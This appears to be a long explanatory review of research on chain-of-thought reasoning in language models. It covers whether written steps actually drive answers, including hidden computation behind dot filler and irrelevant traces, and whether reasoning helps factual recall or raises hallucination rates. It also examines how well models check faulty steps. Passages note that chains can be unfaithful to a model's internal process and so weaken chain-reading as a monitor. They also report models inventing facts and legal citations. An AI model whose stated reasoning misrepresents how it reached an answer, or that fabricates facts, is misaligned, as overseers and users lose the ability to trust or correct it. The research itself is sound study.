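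On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote scored 0.005 or less, meaning they changed the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. For Qwen3.6-35B, the share was nearly 60%. Some of these steps were checks that the model wrote out correctly and then did not use. In another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

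Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance without editing anything. At each point in a chain, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes to that probability:

$$A(\text{step}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{earlier steps and this step}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{earlier steps})$$

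In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up, and the probability did not change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Chains for AIME problems, which are hard for the small Qwen3 models in this study, almost always contained at least one step that made a clear difference. Chains for easier problems contained such a step less often.

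Du and colleagues also compared the smallest model with its thinking mode off and on. With the mode on, the model writes a much longer chain, and the share of responses with a high probability of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Each of the 50 attempts included a full chain, so a high probability at the start shows that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write out its reasoning. Du and colleagues conclude that the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to write, but the measurement doesn't support that. They would have to make the model answer without any steps to show that it already had the answer.

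### Steps that mean nothing to a reader

Several experiments remove the meaning from the steps. The earliest altered the worked examples in the prompt. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) reports that a model scored 48.5% on GSM8K after examples with valid reasoning, 39.5% after examples with invalid reasoning and 15.4% after examples with no steps. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found a similarly small loss from invalid reasoning on BIG-Bench Hard.

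In these experiments, the bad logic was in the examples, while the model's own chains looked much like its usual ones. The examples may only have prompted the model to write out steps, which it could already do. The experiments show that a model doesn't need valid examples to copy, but they don't show whether its own steps need to be valid.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, addressed that gap by training small models from nothing. Their task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. A standard search program, A*, solves such mazes by exploring the most promising cells first, and it can print each cell as it considers it. This printout, or trace, served as the chain of thought, and a program could check every line of it. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes each, in three versions:

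| What the training examples contained | Test mazes solved | Valid traces among solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| The path only | 10.0% | none written |
| The correct trace, then the path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| The trace of a different maze, then the path | 83.3% | 0% |

The third model learned to write a long search record unrelated to the maze it was given, yet it gave a correct path slightly more often than the model trained on correct traces. The gap was much larger on a second type of maze, where the third model scored 89.1% and the other 56.2%. Accuracy dipped when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggested to the researchers that a consistent format helps more than correct content.

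The irrelevant trace can't have given the model any information about where the walls were. It did supply a long run of extra tokens, and the network does some computation at every token. The third model must have learned to compute the path during that run without writing out any of the steps.

The second model may still have used its correct traces, since the two models were trained differently and may have learned different methods. For 97.7% of the mazes that the second model solved, the trace was valid and led to the same path. But the connection weakened on difficult mazes. For a version trained on fewer examples, only 51.8% of the correct answers to the hardest mazes came with a valid trace.

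Strings of dots, like an irrelevant trace, can improve a model's answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed this in models trained to write dots in place of readable steps, but it worked only with suitable training. When the researchers mixed dot sequences with chains tailored to each problem, the dots gave no benefit at some problem lengths. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that some of the largest models perform multi-step computations while writing dots or counting up from one. The researchers could recover the intermediate results from the network's internal activity, although the visible text contained none of them.

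So a model can reach a right answer through steps it never writes, but it may not do this in ordinary use, when it is free to write something useful.

### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* disagree sharply about what these results mean. Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State University group behind the maze study, thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain works like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words matter only if they make the right answer more likely to come next, and they don't have to describe how to reach it.

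Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, put the idea more formally. Some extra text may raise a model's chance of solving a task, and training teaches the model to write that text itself. The text need not make sense to people. They add that readable chains can do harm. In an experiment, people who could not check the answers themselves were more likely to accept wrong ones when shown a model's steps or a summary than when shown the answer alone.

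Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds almost the opposite view, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". He dismissed the critical papers of 2025, especially *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Apple researchers, which reported that reasoning models failed completely beyond a certain level of complexity. Bubeck blamed the failures on a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem.

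Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute holds a view compatible with parts of both. She says writing a chain improves results, but that the text need not be faithful to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed.

Kambhampati's account fits the maze models and would explain why a change of tone can affect accuracy, but it fits the altered sums badly. When GPT-4o-mini answered 27, it took the false total from the text and halved it instead of recalling the answer to the button problem, which is 28. Kambhampati could reply that halving a number is also retrieved from training, but if every correct operation counts as retrieval, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Recall of stored answers can't explain new results either. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Kambhampati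 accepts the achievement and suggests that models combine familiar steps into something that a checker can then verify.

Bubeck is right that newer models do better on several of these tests, contradicting themselves less on paired questions and recovering more often from false equations. But recent models, including Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, were among those with many unused steps, and the work on dots used models near the frontier. The Apple study measured whether models got the right answer, so its results being out of date would not settle whether chains are faithful.

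His claim about human-like reasoning is hard for outsiders to test. He told Quanta Magazine that anyone could read the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof, but OpenAI released a rewritten summary instead. According to Quanta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw chains of their reasoning models. Without them, outsiders can't alter a step and see whether the answer changes.

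Mitchell's three points have the best support, though whether the last one holds depends on the task. Removing half of a chain lowered accuracy only slightly on MATH, where strong models write more steps than they need. A model at the limit of its ability may write fewer unneeded steps.

### Tasks that are too hard without written steps

If a model can't solve a problem without writing out steps, it seems that its answer must depend on those steps. Results on problems of varying difficulty mostly support this. Errors planted in the chain carried through to the answer ten times as often on BIG-Bench Hard as on GSM8K, and nearly every AIME chain had a step that changed the odds of the final answer.

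The argument can fail, as the maze results show. The models solved only 10% of the mazes without a trace, so the task was too hard to do directly, but they solved 83% with irrelevant traces. A model may therefore need the extra tokens but not their content. Comparing accuracy with and without a chain can't show whether the content matters too.

The better test is to keep the chain but change its content on a task the model finds hard. When Jia and Mu altered a number in the chain for multi-step arithmetic problems, nearly two thirds of the answers became wrong. The model had ordinary training and had not been specially trained to write dots or irrelevant traces, and on most of these problems it was using the numbers in its chain. When altering a number doesn't change the answer, as on most GSM8K problems, this suggests that the model could have reached the answer another way, by recalculating,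 remembering it or doing the sum internally.

A mistake in the chain is therefore a poor reason to reject an answer when the question is easy for the model, but a much better one when the question is hard. Jia and Mu see this as a problem for monitoring models by reading their chains, because the text has little to do with the answer on easy tasks, and errors on hard tasks spread before anyone can intervene. The second concern seems overstated for users who can wait, since the error remains in the text and they may still find it before acting on the answer.

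## Does reasoning make factual answers more accurate?

A model that can't recall 28 divided by 2 can calculate it, then check the result by doubling 14. Most facts can't be worked out or checked this way. The chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2018, and nothing else about her life rules out 2019. Without a search tool, a model can check the year only by recalling it again.

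Written steps can still help if the answer combines facts that the model can already retrieve, as when it works out George Harrison's age from two dates. They might also help the model retrieve a fact that it learned but can't produce immediately, or expose a conflict between two imperfectly learned dates, so that it answers "I don't know". But every extra claim in a chain of thought may be false, and one false premise can lead a valid argument to a wrong answer.

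### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps with simple questions that need only one fact. It used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. None had access to search. Each model has the same stored knowledge in both modes, so that knowledge can't explain a difference between them.

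Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from questions that were hard for GPT-4. The other half came from EntityQuestions, which generates questions from fixed templates. The researchers chose four templates with many possible answers: who wrote a work, who someone married, which company makes a product, and which label represents a musician.

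They sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. Reasoning raised it for every model on both question sets. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. The gap often widened with more attempts. To sum up the effect, the researchers averaged the relative gain over all values of *k* up to 100, giving more weight to larger ones. If *A*ₖ is pass@*k* with reasoning on and *B*ₖ is pass@*k* with it off, and the weights from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050, the average is

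$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1 \right)$$

The gain at 100 attempts counts 100 times as much as the gain at one. Ω therefore mostly measures whether a model can ever produce the right answer, which matters less to someone who asks once. Ω was highest for the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, perhaps because the stronger models can already recall more without reasoning.

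High values of *k* can also reward guessing. If reasoning made a model spread its guesses over more years, the correct year, 2018, would be more likely to appear among 100 answers even if the model's recall was no better. The EntityQuestions results are stronger evidence of recall, because 100 guessed names would rarely include the right author or spouse.

Reasoning improves accuracy even on questions that need only one fact, and combining facts can't explain those gains. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions are of this kind. If reasoning helped mainly by combining facts, it should help more on the rest, which need more than one. Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that it did, though there were so few of these questions that the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

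### Why would steps help memory?

The researchers tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is that extra tokens help regardless of their meaning, as the irrelevant traces did in the maze experiment. To test this, they replaced each chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, well above the results without reasoning.

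Training might have made the model better at answering in reasoning mode, whatever the chain contains. To rule this out, the researchers also tried a chain with the filler sentence written only once. The model did worse with this chain than with the long one, so length itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

For example, the model answered the Pennington question incorrectly without reasoning (2019) and correctly with it (2018), although its chain only restated the question and planned a search that it couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 when given the long filler, but it answered incorrectly when given the single sentence.

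The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve, which the researchers call factual priming. They extracted the facts from each chain, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. As a control, they gave it meaningless text of similar length. The facts helped much more than the meaningless text and recovered most of the gain in pass@*k*.

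For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings. It still answered correctly after the researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth but kept the rest of the list. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

Some lists still mentioned the right answer in another context, which could have served as a hint. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still helped more than the filler did.

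Gekhman and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from recalled facts. That fits the results over many attempts better than the results on a single attempt, where meaningless text produced roughly three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and an even larger share on EntityQuestions. When a user gets only one answer, much of the improvement may therefore come from computation that the chain doesn't show.

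### False facts in the chain

If related facts help, false ones might mislead. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with a search engine, and set aside chains with no facts or with facts it couldn't judge. These are the shares of the remaining chains that ended in a right answer:

| Question set | Every fact true | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
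| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Gemini was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so some true but obscure facts may have been labeled false. The researchers checked ten facts of each kind by hand and found all 20 labels accurate, but with only ten checks per kind, the error rate for each kind could still be about one in four.

Question difficulty is a bigger problem, because a question about an obscure person is likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers, even if neither causes the other. The researchers therefore compared chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten true-fact chains and ten false-fact chains. They plotted each question's success rate with true-fact chains on the horizontal axis and with false-fact chains on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points should lie around a line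 with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which the researchers took as evidence that false facts are associated with wrong answers even when difficulty is the same.

However, chance can also push the slope below 1. If a question's true-fact chains do unusually well by luck, its other chains will probably do worse than them. Suppose false facts did no harm and the questions' real success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The expected slope would be about 0.83 with ten true-fact chains per question, and about 0.96 with 50. The reported slopes are therefore weak evidence unless most groups were much larger than ten.

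Another result in the paper suggests that the effect is real but small. The researchers simulated picking one chain at random for each question, first from all chains, then from those that stated facts, and then from those whose facts were all true. Expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 27.9% to 30.2% and then to 31.3%. Requiring the facts to be true added only 1.1 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified and 1.4 on EntityQuestions. Most of the 15-point gap on SimpleQA-Verified therefore seems to come from easy questions, which have more chains without false facts.

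Even a clear gap within questions would not show that the false facts caused the wrong answers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* that the researchers observed these facts and did not insert them. A model that starts by identifying the wrong person may state false facts about that person and then give the wrong answer, and correcting one of those facts might not change the answer. Planted errors like Jia and Mu's are better evidence of cause, though some of theirs stated a wrong answer outright. A direct test would change one supporting fact in a chain about a simple question without mentioning the answer.

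### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The results so far favour reasoning, but in April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures. The rates were 33% for o3 and 16% for o1. Both were reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference, but it does show that a model can be better at mathematics and programming and still make more false claims about people.

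Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with related models that don't reason. They found that the direction of the change depended on the training. Some developers first have a model imitate long worked chains and then apply reinforcement learning. Others use only one of these two stages. These are some of the accuracy figures, before and after reasoning was added, on SimpleQA and the easier TriviaQA:

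| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
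| Imitation only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning improved on both tests. The three trained only by reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA, and the five trained only by imitation got worse on average across the two tests. Yao and colleagues describe two behaviors that could explain the declines. Some models repeated the same faulty idea in different words, and some gave an answer that didn't match their chain of thought. The probabilities these models assigned to their answers were also a poorer guide to whether the answers were right.

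Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, since the developers also changed the data and the rewards. The exception is Qwen3-32B, where the researchers compared two modes of the same model. Its small gains are consistent with those in *Thinking to Recall*. The study also treats lower accuracy as evidence of hallucination, but a model that loops until it runs out of space loses accuracy without necessarily stating anything false.

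Researchers still disagree about models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and Ng in which reinforcement learning often increased hallucinations even after the imitation stage. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none showing, under matched conditions, that a single change made a model both better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. They say this leaves the question open, because most of the studies were not designed to answer it.

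### Questions about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested whether models admit ignorance. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it began or happened, and where. Declining is the only correct response to the last three kinds of question, so they counted any other response as a hallucination. These are some of the rates for invented terms:

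| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |

The reasoning models did worse than most of the non-reasoning models, and Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more. But the models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the gap may have other causes. Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, did worst in this table. The distilled DeepSeek model was trained only by imitation, which tended to lower accuracy in the study by Yao and colleagues.

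When the researchers changed only the reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B invented a location for 72.7% of the terms at low effort and 43.9% at medium. The true difference may be smaller, because the model often ran out of space at medium effort and the researchers counted only chains that reached an answer. If many of the unfinished chains would have ended in an invented location, the medium rate is too low.

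GPT-OSS-20B almost never said that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it accepted the same kinds of names when the question presupposed that they existed. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that the model doesn't check whether the term is real. A chain of thought that began with this check might reveal the model's uncertainty, which could be why medium reasoning effort helped.

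A low rate on this test is not always a sign of good judgement, because the models that declined most often, including Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to decline more questions about real things. Of 64 sampled responses that declined, 11 still contained false information about something else. One model doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash" but described a collision at Los Angeles airport that the researchers could not verify.

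### Accuracy, errors and declining to answer

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a model that declines less often can become more accurate while also making more errors.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without reasoning, and we compare it with two possible versions that reason. One mainly guesses more, while the other mainly recalls more.

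| | No reasoning | Reasons and guesses more | Reasons and recalls more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong | 200 | 500 | 150 |
| Declined | 500 | 100 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 40% | 56% | 27% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 83% | 25% |

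Both versions are right 40% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The first version answered 400 questions that the original model had declined and got 100 of them right. The original might have done just as well if made to guess. The second version got 100 more right and 50 fewer wrong than the original, and more guessing alone would be unlikely to produce that result.

Whether the extra guesses are worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, 100 more right answers make up for 300 more wrong ones only if an error does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer usually loses no points, but it is not true in court. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court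 cases involving citations invented by AI. In one, the court fined lawyers more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

OpenAI's models fit the guessing pattern. On PersonQA, o3 was right more often than o1 (59% against 47%) but also wrong more often. If the accuracy and error rates are both shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer about 37% and o3 about 8%. On balance, o3 was right on about 12 of every 29 extra questions it attempted. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more accurate and more inaccurate ones.

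This also resolves most of the apparent conflict between *Thinking to Recall* and PhantomBench. *Thinking to Recall* counted right answers, so its main measure doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know." PhantomBench asked about things that don't exist, so better recall couldn't produce a right answer. A model that recalled more and also guessed more would do better in the first study and worse in the second.

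The experiment with lists of facts suggests that the gains in *Thinking to Recall* come at least partly from better recall, not only from more guessing. The model was prompted to predict an answer whether the list held real facts or filler, and the real facts still helped more.

A model's willingness to answer can also change without any change in its knowledge. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) describes a First Page Sage study in which a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. Larger models don't necessarily decline more often. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms in PhantomBench, compared with 26% for the 8B version.

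### Newer models and more reasoning

Newer models answer far more factual questions correctly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 70.2% of SimpleQA-Verified right in April 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier model, scored about 28% with reasoning on, only about seven points higher than with it off. Most of the progress since then therefore probably comes from better models and not from reasoning alone.

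Hallucination rates vary much more between models. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, as in the last row of the worked example. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, listed rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5's rate means that when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining, not that 86% of all its answers were wrong.

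In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some questions and corrected others, so later rates are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On the new version, Voss reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The minimum matters because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. If the definition of the rate is unchanged, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions.

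Developers' own figures are harder to interpret. Blake reports that the factual error rate on OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra at low reasoning effort. Without the share of questions the model declined to answer, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from better recall. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the hallucination test in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which did not give the number of questions.

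More reasoning effort has no consistent effect on hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) asks models about a synthetic grid world, so recall from training should matter little. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% whether its reasoning was off or at low, medium or high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at maximum effort.

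These results contrast with the fall in GPT-OSS-20B's hallucination rate on invented terms, but the tasks are different. More reasoning about an invented term can help only by leading the model to decline to answer. A question about causes in a grid world has an answer that the model must infer, and a longer chain gives it more opportunities to infer the wrong one. Yu and colleagues also note that a model's willingness to answer can change with its reasoning budget, so its hallucination rate may rise at one level of effort and fall at the next. Testers would have to report right, wrong and declined answers separately at each level to find out whether extra effort improves a model's knowledge.

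## Can a person or another model find the faulty step?

A false claim in a chain of thought can read like the true ones around it, so finding it usually requires checking the steps one at a time. A step checker is a person, model or program that judges a chain's steps, not only its answer. Experts are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the checker.

### How a step checker works

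The chain about the two recipes gave 20 instructions for the first recipe, twice as many (40) for the second, and a total of 40. A checker splits this chain into three steps and judges each one using the question and the steps before it. The first two steps are right. The third leaves out the first recipe's 20 instructions, so the checker reports an error at step 3.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) describes how to do this with a language model. Software splits the chain at blank lines or, if the layout gives no clue, has a model insert markers between the steps. For each step *k*, the checking model sees the question and steps 1 to *k*, writes its own reasoning about step *k*, and ends with a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect. The probabilities of those two tokens give the step a score:

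$$s_k = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

Other checkers, called process reward models, score each step without writing any reasoning. Developers can also use step scores as rewards when they train a model.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. A common choice is the lowest score, since one bad step can make an argument invalid. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* got better results from a kind of average, perhaps because wrongly flagging one step then lowers the overall score less.

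Most checkers report only the first error, because people disagree about how to label the steps after it. Suppose the recipe chain had then correctly halved its wrong total of 40 to get 20. The checking prompt in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) would accept that step, because the prompt allows valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result. The prompt in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) would reject it, because each step must rest on the question and on steps already verified. Both prompts would still place the first error at step 3.

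This rule doesn't settle whether a gap in an argument counts as an error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs its checker to stop at any unjustified leap, while the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues did not count a missing proof as an error. Two good checkers with different instructions can therefore identify different steps in the same chain as faulty.

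The step that looks wrong is sometimes not where the mistake began, which is the problem that *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) is named after. For example, a chain might misread 60 miles per hour as 60 kilometres per hour in step 2 and conclude in step 6 that a short journey takes all day. A reader will notice step 6 rather than the original error. *GPRM* (2026) therefore uses later steps to help check each one. It checks whether the step is correct in itself, whether later steps use it reasonably, and whether it still helps to answer the question. The drawback is that this requires a finished chain, so to check a step while a model is still working, the software must first have the model complete the solution.

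Checking every step also creates more chances for false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a sound ten-step chain only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. Checking each step five times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to about 99%. But repetition corrects only random mistakes, so a checker that consistently treats the tibial nerve as the one that lifts the foot will approve the same false step all five times.

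### Detecting an error and locating it

A checker detects an error if it flags a flawed chain, and locates the error if it also names the faulty step. If a checker reads 100 flawed chains, flags 80, and names the faulty step in 60 of those, it has detected 80% of the errors and located 60%.

ProcessBench, a widely used test of locating errors, has 3,400 solutions to maths problems. Twelve models wrote them, and people marked the first error in each, if there was one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) sets out three ways to fail: missing an error, naming the wrong step, and rejecting a sound solution. If *L* is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right step, and *S* is the share of sound solutions it passes, the score is

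$$F_1 = \frac{2LS}{L + S}$$

The checker in the example would score 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5, which is 0.72, or 72 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A checker that passed everything would score zero, because it would never locate an error.

These are some of the average scores from *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*:

| Checker | How it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Reads the whole solution once | 61.2 |
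| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scores the steps without writing any reasoning | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reads the whole solution once | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reads the whole solution eight times and votes | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Checks each step separately | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Checks each step separately, repeatedly, and votes | 82.8 |

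The DeepSeek model had no special training as a checker, yet with enough computation it beat a process reward model more than twice its size. The solutions average between seven and eight steps, so reading a whole solution eight times takes about as much computation as checking each step once. Checking the steps separately worked slightly better than the eight readings, and the advantage was larger for another model, QwQ-32B-Preview (75.3 against 71.5).

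These scores are from 2025, and many of the problems are easy by current standards. Later tests use harder or different material. In Hard2Verify, people also mark the first error in mathematical solutions, while *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers models that use tools. *AgentProcessBench* reports how many steps a checker labels correctly and, separately, how often the checker finds the first error, because a few very long runs can dominate a count of steps.

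*C2-Faith* (2026) planted steps that did not follow from the ones before. All three models it tested caught the problem in 79.8% of cases, but they named the exact step less often. Their location scores rose when nearby steps also counted as correct. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had found the right region, but accepting more steps also makes it easier to be right by chance. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make on their own.

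### Eight models check 237 physics chains

Yeadon and colleagues avoided planted errors. They had eight models check the 237 physics chains from frontier models, of which 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained an error. Physicists and models had labelled the chains beforehand. These are the results when the checkers saw the question and the chain but no correct answer:

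| Checker | Flawed chains flagged | Sound chains passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |

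Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages, so a checker that guesses scores 0.5. DeepSeek caught almost every flawed chain because it flagged nearly every chain. About 46% of the chains it flagged were flawed, compared with about 45% of all chains, so its warnings were almost worthless. Claude Fable 5 was much more useful, since only roughly 19% of the chains it passed were flawed.

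The eight models had more trouble locating the errors, naming the right step in only 26.1% of the flawed chains on average. The ProcessBench formula combines this figure with the average share of sound chains passed to give a score of about 37. The group includes several weak models and the questions are much harder, so the gap from 82.8 doesn't mean that checkers have become worse.

Unclear labels account for some of the failures. Annotators in the pilot study often disagreed about the exact step, and pairs of them named the same or a neighbouring step only 64.3% of the time. On the 19 chains where the physicists, the labelling models and the final label all agreed on the step, the checkers located 38.2% of the errors. When Yeadon and colleagues also accepted a neighbouring step as correct, the checkers' score rose by 11.1 percentage points, but the score of randomly placed flags would have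 risen by 13.6. The near misses are therefore no evidence that the checkers had almost found the error. The region-finding results in *C2-Faith* would need the same correction for chance.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the checkers the correct answer, told them it was known to be correct, and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. It was 0.712 when the same answer was presented as an unverified suggestion.

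Nearly all of the improvement in catching errors came from chains with wrong answers, where the share that the checkers flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 chains that contained an error but reached the right answer, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0), so there is no evidence of a gain and perhaps a small loss. Among all chains with right answers, balanced accuracy barely moved, from 0.586 to 0.597. When the researchers told seven of the models that a chain's wrong answer was correct, the share of these flawed chains that the models flagged was 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer.

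Comparing answers takes no understanding of physics. A program that flags a chain whenever its final answer differs from the correct one would catch all 83 chains with wrong answers, miss all 24 with hidden errors, and pass all 130 sound ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) \approx 0.888$$

This beats the score the best model got without seeing the answer, although the program doesn't read the steps and can't locate an error. When given the answer, the much weaker Qwen3-32B also flagged 96.2% of the chains with wrong answers, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 (98.8%).

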